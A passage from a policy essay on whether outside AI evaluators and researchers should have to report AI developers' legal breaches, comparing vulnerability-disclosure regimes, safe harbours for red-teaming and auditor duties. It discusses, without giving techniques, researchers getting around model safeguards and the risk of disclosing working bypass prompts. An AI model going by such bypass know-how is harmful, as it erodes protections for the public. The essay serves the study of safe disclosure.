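It is harder to show that the 2021 rules led to more attacks. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state-linked groups were using more "zero-days", vulnerabilities with no patch available, and thought the rules were a likely cause. But Recorded Future counted 12 zero-days reportedly used by China in 2023 and only five in 2024. It suspects stockpiling, though it concedes that the fall may be partly because such attacks are hard to detect and attribute. Apparently both a rise and a fall can be taken as signs that the state is exploiting the reports, so the trend is weak evidence either way.

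Governments can use early reports for defence too. Cary and Del Rosso think the Chinese system might help security companies detect attacks before a patch exists, if those companies can see the reports. They still advise the United States not to copy it. The American government isn't equipped to defend private networks, and vendors took only about nine days to patch a reported vulnerability in 2018–2019, which leaves little time to act on a report.

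Reporting that a developer broke the law is usually less dangerous than disclosing how to bypass a safeguard. For example, a report that a developer never ran a promised biosecurity test reveals that the model may be unsafe, but it contains no prompts an attacker could use. The risk is greater when the only way to prove a violation is to show that a safeguard fails. In that case, if the law doesn't require full details immediately, the researcher could tell the regulator that she has proof and share the working prompts only with the developer until it fixes the problem.

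### The EU's rule for manufacturers

The EU Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software to report vulnerabilities that an attacker has already exploited. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix being available. Manufacturers send the reports to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A manufacturer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

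Researchers have no duty to report under the Act, though they can do so voluntarily. If a researcher proves she can break into a smart lock, the manufacturer doesn't have to notify anyone either, because she isn't a malicious actor. If burglars start using the same flaw, the manufacturer must give notice within 24 hours of learning that they are doing so.

| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
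|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Providers of hardware and software | Manufacturers of hardware and software |
| Trigger | Any vulnerability in the product | A vulnerability that a malicious actor has exploited |
| Recipient | Industry ministry, which shares reports with other state bodies | National response team and ENISA |
| Deadline | Two days | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a notification |
| Researchers | Encouraged to report, with limits on publication | May report voluntarily |

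Dozens of security experts criticised an earlier draft in an open letter in October 2023. They warned that it would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unpatched vulnerabilities, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They also feared manufacturers would be less willing to work with researchers, since each report from a researcher could trigger another round of notifications. They wanted to ban agencies from using the reports for surveillance or attacks, and to let manufacturers delay reporting a vulnerability until a fix was available.

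EU legislators kept the 24-hour deadline, but they let national response teams delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances and excluded good-faith research from the definition of exploitation. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws also helps. Scott and colleagues argue that reporting a past attack is less risky than reporting a flaw attackers haven't found, because at least one attacker already knows how to exploit it. A leak could still make matters worse by informing others.

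The European duty is three months old, so it is too early to tell whether it has deterred anyone. Any effect on researchers would be indirect, through manufacturers that no longer welcome their reports. An AI law could similarly make developers pass on outsiders' reports of breaches, much as section 10A makes a company's board notify the SEC. But a developer that broke the law deliberately, unlike a manufacturer with a flaw to fix and customers to protect, would have a strong reason to ignore the outsider.

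### Testing AI models without permission

Evaluators under contract have the developer's permission to test its models, but independent researchers usually work under the same terms of service as any other user. These terms commonly forbid requesting dangerous content and trying to get around safeguards, both of which safety researchers often need to do.

Suppose a researcher plans to send a chatbot 200 prompts to find out whether it will help poison a city's water supply. After the 50th, an automated system closes her account. She can't finish the study or repeat her earlier tests, and she may lose access to the tool for other work. If she opens a second account, she breaks the terms again and makes it easier for the developer to argue that she had no authorisation. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he published images suggesting that its image generator could reproduce film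 stills, and banned him again when he continued from a new account.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and allows companies to sue over it. Someone who merely breaks a chatbot's terms is unlikely to face prosecution. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, as Scott and colleagues note. But the department can change this policy, the policy doesn't stop a developer from suing, and testing a chatbot for racial bias may not count as security research.

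Researchers have some reason to fear legal action even when their work serves the public. Scott and colleagues mention a German researcher who came under investigation after finding vulnerabilities in a political campaign's app, and a journalist whom the state of Missouri threatened with legal action after the journalist discovered that an official website exposed social security numbers.

For AI, though, the evidence that researchers are deterred is mostly testimony. Researchers have described bans and their fear of lawsuits, and more than 100 people signed an open letter in 2024 asking developers for protection. These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how many studies it has prevented. The signers also had an interest in better access. On the other hand, any count would probably miss researchers who quietly dropped projects because of the terms of service. Models with downloadable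 weights avoid part of the problem because researchers can run them on their own computers, without an account that a developer could close.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two commitments for developers. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the developer's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. The second, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to close researchers' accounts for such work.

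A promise not to suspend researchers' accounts is harder to keep than a promise not to sue them, because a developer's automated filter can't easily tell a researcher asking about nerve agents from a terrorist. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance, since a developer that chose the researchers itself could leave out its critics. They also wanted developers to explain suspensions and offer a proper appeal.

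The following year, Longpre and colleagues (2025) argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that protection wasn't sufficient, because researchers often had nowhere to send their findings. They made three proposals:

- Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it, and would follow agreed rules for testing.
- Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, and would promise legal protection to those who take part.
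- A coordinating centre would pass each report to every organisation that needs it.

A shared reporting centre would help because the same flaw often affects several models. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also defeat those of four others. At present, a researcher who finds such a prompt would have to find the right contact at each company and accept five sets of terms. A centre could also tell the companies about the flaw before telling the public, as similar centres have done in computer security for decades.

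Neither paper proposes a duty to report breaches of the law. A flaw report would describe what a model does and would seldom reveal that its developer had skipped a required test. But the standard report could include a box for a suspected breach, and the centre could forward any report with that box filled in to a regulator.

### Who has adopted these protections

Adoption of safe harbours is patchy and mostly voluntary. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against people who test their most capable models, on the conditions described earlier. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, published a safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt.

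Some developers also pay for particular findings. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method of defeating all the biological safeguards in one of its products, but participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Researchers accepted into programmes like this need not fear a ban, but they need the developer's permission to discuss findings they could otherwise have published freely.

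Governments have done less for AI researchers specifically. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI because it found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from account bans and terms of service, which copyright law doesn't control. California's SB 53 became law in 2025 without the safe harbour that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended three months earlier.

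### A duty that comes with immunity

A duty to report could help independent researchers as well as evaluators if it came with immunity, because a developer couldn't easily blame them for doing what the law required. Clear rules could also help a researcher whose cautious university lawyer might otherwise advise her to delete her results.

Since 2023, researchers in Belgium have been able to look for vulnerabilities in an organisation's computer systems without its permission and without committing a crime. They must act without fraudulent intent, do no more than is necessary to prove a flaw, promptly report it to both the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre, and get the centre's consent before publishing. A researcher who finds a flaw and doesn't report it faces no separate fine, but she loses her protection against a hacking charge.

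The Belgian conditions on publication resemble China's, and researchers who value their freedom to publish may dislike them for the same reason. Belgium, however, offers researchers immunity in return. Duan and Xie's summary of the Chinese rules lists penalties for people who mishandle a vulnerability but no immunity for those who report one properly.

For AI, immunity would have to cover the testing as well as the report. Otherwise, a researcher who discovered a breach by sending forbidden prompts would have to give the regulator written evidence that she had broken the terms of service, and the developer might later obtain it. She would be better off not testing the model. The immunity would also have to stop the developer from closing her account, which protection from lawsuits and prosecution doesn't do. Even with these protections, a hobbyist who had never heard of the reporting duty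 could break the law by finding a breach and not reporting it.

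## The cases compared, and how a duty could avoid deterring research

Belgium gives security researchers immunity if they report the flaws they find, while the United States can fine a company's auditor for staying silent. The table compares these two arrangements with eight others in which people report on somebody else. It leaves out developers, software manufacturers and pilots because they mostly report on themselves.

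| Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty for silence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel, by majority vote | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or that a model has systemic risk | AI Office | None | None | Developers can't see the panel's internal papers |
| EU notified body | Its own decision against a certificate | Notifying authority | None stated | Possible loss of licence | None in Article 45 |
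| EU authorised representative | Reason to consider the developer in breach | AI Office | Immediately | Unclear | None in Article 54 |
| Illinois auditor | A material deviation from Section 10 | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | None for the auditor, 30 days for the developer | None in the Act | None in the Act |
| Massachusetts evaluator (Senate bill) | Completing an evaluation | The developer, then the public | 30 days after delivery | None specific | Possibly a ban on discrimination |
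| Auditor of a US public company | A likely, material illegal act that the company hasn't put right | The board, then the SEC | One business day each for the board and the firm | Fines or suspension | No private lawsuits over the report |
| Auditor of an EU bank or listed company | Information that may lead to a material breach or threaten the company's survival | The company's supervisor | Promptly | National sanctions | A good-faith report breaks no confidentiality rule |
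| US bank | Suspicion of money laundering | FinCEN | Usually 30 days | Fines | No lawsuits over the report |
| American teacher or doctor | Suspicion of child abuse | Child protection services | Usually at once | Usually a criminal penalty | Immunity for good-faith reports |
| Belgian security researcher | Finding a flaw without permission to look | The organisation and the national cybersecurity centre | Promptly | Loss of immunity | No hacking charge |

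Most of the duties fall on people who hold a licence, get paid for the work, or both. The main exceptions are researchers in Belgium and adults in the American states that require every adult to report child abuse. Penalties are easier to enforce against licence holders because the state can take the licence away. AI evaluators have no licence to lose, but removal from California's new registry of AI auditors could serve as a penalty if developers had to choose their auditors from it. CIO Dive reports that the registry sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

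The articles that impose duties on notified bodies and representatives contain no immunity, whereas the duties outside AI all come with some kind. Those older immunities mostly stop lawsuits and prosecutions. None of them requires a client to rehire an auditor who reported it, and losing the client is often the bigger worry for an AI evaluator.

The ten cases suggest that a duty to report AI models would be unusual if it came with neither licences nor immunity. They are too few to show that either makes a duty work, especially as lawmakers tend to adopt them together.

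### One missing test under seven sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer's published framework promises an outside biosecurity test before every release, but in February 2028 the developer releases a model without one. In March, an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement finds the release checklist, with "not run" written beside the test. The case assumes that the developer is large enough for all the laws to apply and has signed the EU code of practice, and that Massachusetts has enacted the Senate's text.

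Skipping the test breaks the law in California and Illinois, which make a developer's framework binding. In the EU, it breaks the voluntary code and may infringe the AI Act.

| Her role | Must | May | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel member | Keep the checklist confidential | Tell the AI Office, or propose an alert if she can argue that the model poses a concrete risk | Publish the checklist or show it to most other members |
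| Evaluator under the EU code | Nothing | Report to the AI Office, if the Whistleblower Directive protects her | Go to the press first, except in a few cases such as imminent danger |
| Illinois auditor | Describe the omission in her signed report, if it is material | Deliver the report early | Call the attorney general, if her confidentiality terms forbid it |
| Massachusetts evaluator | Judge whether the developer's risk report is complete, and publish her review | Mention the missing test in the review | Reveal documents that reasonable confidentiality terms cover |
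| Embedded evaluator | Whatever her agreement requires | Publish her conclusions, under terms like METR's | Contact a regulator, unless her agreement or a whistleblower law allows it |
| Unpaid researcher | Nothing | Report or publish what she worked out from public sources | Reveal the checklist, if she saw it under a bounty programme's confidentiality terms |
| Evaluator with a duty like section 10A | Tell management, then the board, then the regulator if nobody puts the matter right | Resign, but still report | Use her contract as an excuse for silence |

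The EU panel member would normally see the checklist only because the AI Office had obtained it, so she would be explaining evidence the office already had.

The evaluator under the EU code has the best legal protection, though it would do little for a Californian evaluator at a Californian developer.

The Illinois auditor is the only one of the first six whose job is to look for this breach. METR (2026), in a comparison of frontier AI laws, calls the Illinois audit procedural, meaning it checks whether the developer followed the required processes but not whether its models are safe. The auditor should therefore catch a skipped test but might accept a badly run one.

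She could also check other documents against the framework. The Illinois General Assembly requires a transparency report with each new model, summarising how far outside evaluators were involved and what else the developer did to follow its framework. If that report described a biosecurity test, the developer would probably have made a false statement as well as skipping the test. If the developer deleted the promise from its framework in March, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but the deletion wouldn't excuse the February release.

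An unpaid researcher can make part of the same comparison without signing anything. If the framework promises an outside test and the transparency report mentions no outside evaluators, she can reasonably suspect from these two public documents that the test wasn't done. She can write to the attorney general the same day, but the auditor who has proof may not be able to.

METR also points out that Illinois amended its general Whistleblower Act to ban retaliation against people who in good faith disclose a violation of the AI law. The amendment doesn't list who may receive the disclosure, so it may protect someone who talks to the press. It is unclear whether the amendment would protect an auditor whose client is the violator.

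The Massachusetts Senate amendment would forbid a developer to "discriminate against any person that has made a disclosure under this chapter". If the Massachusetts evaluator's published review counts as a disclosure, the developer couldn't refuse to hire her again because of it. But the clause sits beside a rule about the developer's own employees, and a court might decide that the clause protects only employees.

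Under a duty like section 10A, the checklist would reach the developer's board quickly only if her organisation decided that the omission was material and that management had failed to deal with it.

### Who would have to report, and about what

Requiring everyone to report child abuse seems to lead to weak reports, which is a reason to limit an AI reporting duty to experts whom a developer or an authority has engaged. The drawback is that independent researchers would not have to report what they find.

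A written agreement that gives access to non-public information would be a better test of who has the duty than payment, since METR took no money for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. Gitau and colleagues propose a similar access test for whistleblower protection. The duty could fall on the evaluator's organisation, as section 10A puts it on the accounting firm, while individual staff would only have to tell a designated colleague, so a junior tester wouldn't face a fine by herself. But her organisation may have even more to lose from a report than she does, so she would also need the right to go to the regulator without its permission.

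Exploratory research also needs an exemption, because Mosk's results suggest that researchers would otherwise switch to models that carried no duty. But a developer could write "exploratory" on every contract. A safer rule would exempt whatever a researcher infers from a model's behaviour, and keep the duty for documents and statements that reveal a breach. An evaluator who got nerve-agent instructions out of a model wouldn't have to work out whether the developer must have skipped a test. If she found the checklist, she would have to report it, whatever she had come to study. Some breaches do show up first as odd behaviour, and nobody would have to report those.

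The duty to report could be triggered by a reasonable belief that a material breach has occurred. That standard lies between the mere suspicion required of a bank and the several conclusions an auditor must reach, and Illinois already uses reasonable belief for developers' incident reports. The word "material" is more difficult. According to the Springfield Business Journal, TechNet, a trade association, objected to "highly subjective determinations" in the Illinois audits, and "material" is open to the same objection.

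A short list of examples would answer much of this objection:

- a required test that nobody ran;
- a result that staff admit they invented;
- an altered log.

The drawback of listing the breaches that experts must report is that developers would learn which ones were left out. Reporting those breaches, or dangers that break no law, would remain voluntary.

### Letting the developer correct the breach first

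Section 10A shows that a duty can give a company the chance to put things right and still end in a report. It also shows the need for a deadline at the start of the process, where it has none. Suppose an AI law allowed ten business days for correction:

1. On Monday 6 March the evaluator's organisation tells the developer about the missing test.
2. On Monday 20 March the ten business days end, and the organisation reports to the board.
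3. By the end of Tuesday 21 March the board must notify the regulator.
4. If it doesn't, the evaluator's organisation must do so by the end of Wednesday 22 March.

The regulator would learn of the breach within 16 days. It should probably receive a short notice even if the developer had corrected the breach by then, because otherwise it couldn't spot a developer that skipped a test before every release and apologised each time. Developers would value the ten days less because of the notice, but they could still use it to explain themselves.

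A dishonest developer could spend the ten days altering records. The evaluator's organisation could reduce this risk by giving a third party a copy of the evidence on the first day. Charnock and colleagues mention such an arrangement for evaluators' notes, though developers may dislike outsiders holding copies of sensitive documents.

An exception for imminent danger would let her go to the authorities immediately. California, New York and Illinois already give developers only 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The exception would be less useful if the authority receiving the report couldn't act on it. Perez (2026) finds in *The Law of Stop* that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give officials no power to halt a running system. The European Commission, however, can restrict or recall a model.

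Officials can also act too hastily on one side's account. Perez describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It argued that the method was narrow and already known. Full access didn't return until 1 July. Hearing from Anthropic first might not have changed the decision, but the episode is a reason to keep the exception narrow.

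### Protecting the people who report

The EU's audit rules and section 10A support giving evaluators both immunity from lawsuits and an override of their confidentiality clauses. The override works best if it covers only reports to the regulator, so that developers don't have to fear publication of their trade secrets, though they would probably still share less with evaluators than they do now. The immunity works best if it requires good faith, since an evaluator acting in bad faith could otherwise misuse it.

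Experts who have immunity may still have to pay a lawyer to explain it. METR advises people to consult a lawyer before they disclose anything, and points them to a legal defence fund for AI whistleblowers that helps with the legal fees. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that people's ability to report serious risks shouldn't depend on charity. A regulator could pay for an hour of independent legal advice out of the fees it charges developers. This would cost very little and might prevent some worthless reports as well as encourage good ones.

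Losing access or future contracts is harder to prevent, and the precedents are weaker. The Massachusetts clause on discrimination might prevent it, depending on how courts read the clause. A milder option would be to make developers disclose a change of evaluator, as public companies do with auditors, since they could still drop one who was slow or incompetent. Stronger protection might leave developers stuck with an evaluator they had good reason to distrust. California's 2025 expert report noted tradeoffs in extending whistleblower protection to contractors and other third parties, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

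Evaluators need protection for honest mistakes, both when they report and when they don't. An evaluator shouldn't have to pay damages for reporting a missing test that turns out to have taken place under another name, or a fine for not reporting an omission she reasonably thought was trivial. Illinois already excuses a misleading statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It would be strange to hold the evaluator to a stricter standard than the company she examines.

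But this safeguard could also undermine the duty more than any other, because any evaluator who kept quiet could claim afterwards that she had thought the breach immaterial, as auditors can under section 10A. One remedy is to require her to write a short, dated note whenever she decides not to report something on the list of examples. The regulator could then penalise her for a missing note, which is easy to prove, without penalising her judgement. Developers that host evaluators may also log what the evaluators open, so there could be a record that she had seen the checklist. Charnock and colleagues discuss such logging as a security measure. The notes would take time, and a court might later order her to hand them over.

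### What the regulator does with a report

China's vulnerability rules best illustrate the risk of sending detailed findings to an agency that might leak or exploit them, so a first report should leave out any working prompts.

Illinois offers a model for storing reports. Officials may show developers' summaries of internal risks only to staff with a specific need to know. They must also "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing incident reports to other parts of government. Applying both rules to evaluators' reports would require spending on staff and secure systems. It would also keep the reports from the public, although Illinois will publish anonymised information about incidents every year from 2029 and could include breaches in it.

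Sending reports to several offices would create more places from which they could be stolen. It could also duplicate work. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing patchwork of state AI laws, and if three states each imposed a duty, an evaluator might have to report one missing test to three offices, with different triggers and deadlines. A single federal recipient would be simpler. One candidate is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to Capitol Releases, a bill called the FRONTIER Act would create this post to receive developers' incident reports. But if that office were slow or unwilling to act, evaluators would have no other office to report to, so the states might reasonably want their own copies.

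### The case for no duty at all

Lawmakers could instead give outside experts a protected right to report, require evaluators to publish their findings, and enforce the duties that developers already have. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) calls whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". The description refers to protections for employees, but it also fits protections for outsiders, because such protections place no burden on people who have nothing to report.

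A right to report can also cover dangers that break no law, as the EU panel's alerts do. Publication can reveal disagreements, such as METR's with Anthropic over its August risk report.

On this view, a duty matters only when an expert knows about a material breach, could safely report it and still says nothing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that evaluators discover 100 breaches a year and the regulator learns of 90 of them through protection and publication. A duty that everyone obeyed could add at most ten. If the duty also made developers restrict access so much that evaluators discovered only 85 breaches, the regulator would learn of at most 85, fewer than the 90 it learned of without the duty.

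This result depends on the assumption that evaluators would voluntarily report 90 of every 100 breaches they find. If they would report only half, the regulator learns of 50 without a duty and 85 with one. There are several reasons to expect hired auditors to report few breaches voluntarily. Legal protection for those who report can't easily make a developer renew an auditor's contract. Publication helps less when the developer decides what to redact, and a developer that has deliberately broken the law won't report itself. An accounting firm that audits a developer for a fee may also be less willing to report than the non-profits that have done most embedded assessments so far.

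A right that everyone has may also go unused. Perez describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to. He died ten days later. The riders were strangers who may not have understood what they were seeing, so the comparison with a trained auditor is loose. But transport companies don't rely on passengers alone, and an employee finally stopped the escalator.

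The other number to estimate is how much access experts would lose under a duty to report. For embedded evaluators, who work at a developer by invitation, this loss could easily outweigh the benefit of extra reports, especially as the non-profits doing this work already choose to publish criticism. The loss should be smaller for Illinois auditors, whom developers will have to hire every year, so the argument for giving them a duty is much stronger.

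Illinois may eventually provide some evidence on how often auditors report breaches when they have no duty to contact the state. If the attorney general sues a developer after 2028 and obtains the auditor's working papers, officials can compare them with the auditor's signed report. If the papers record many breaches that the report omits, that would suggest that a right to speak isn't enough. If the two match, a duty to contact the state would mainly let officials learn of breaches sooner and without the developer's redactions.
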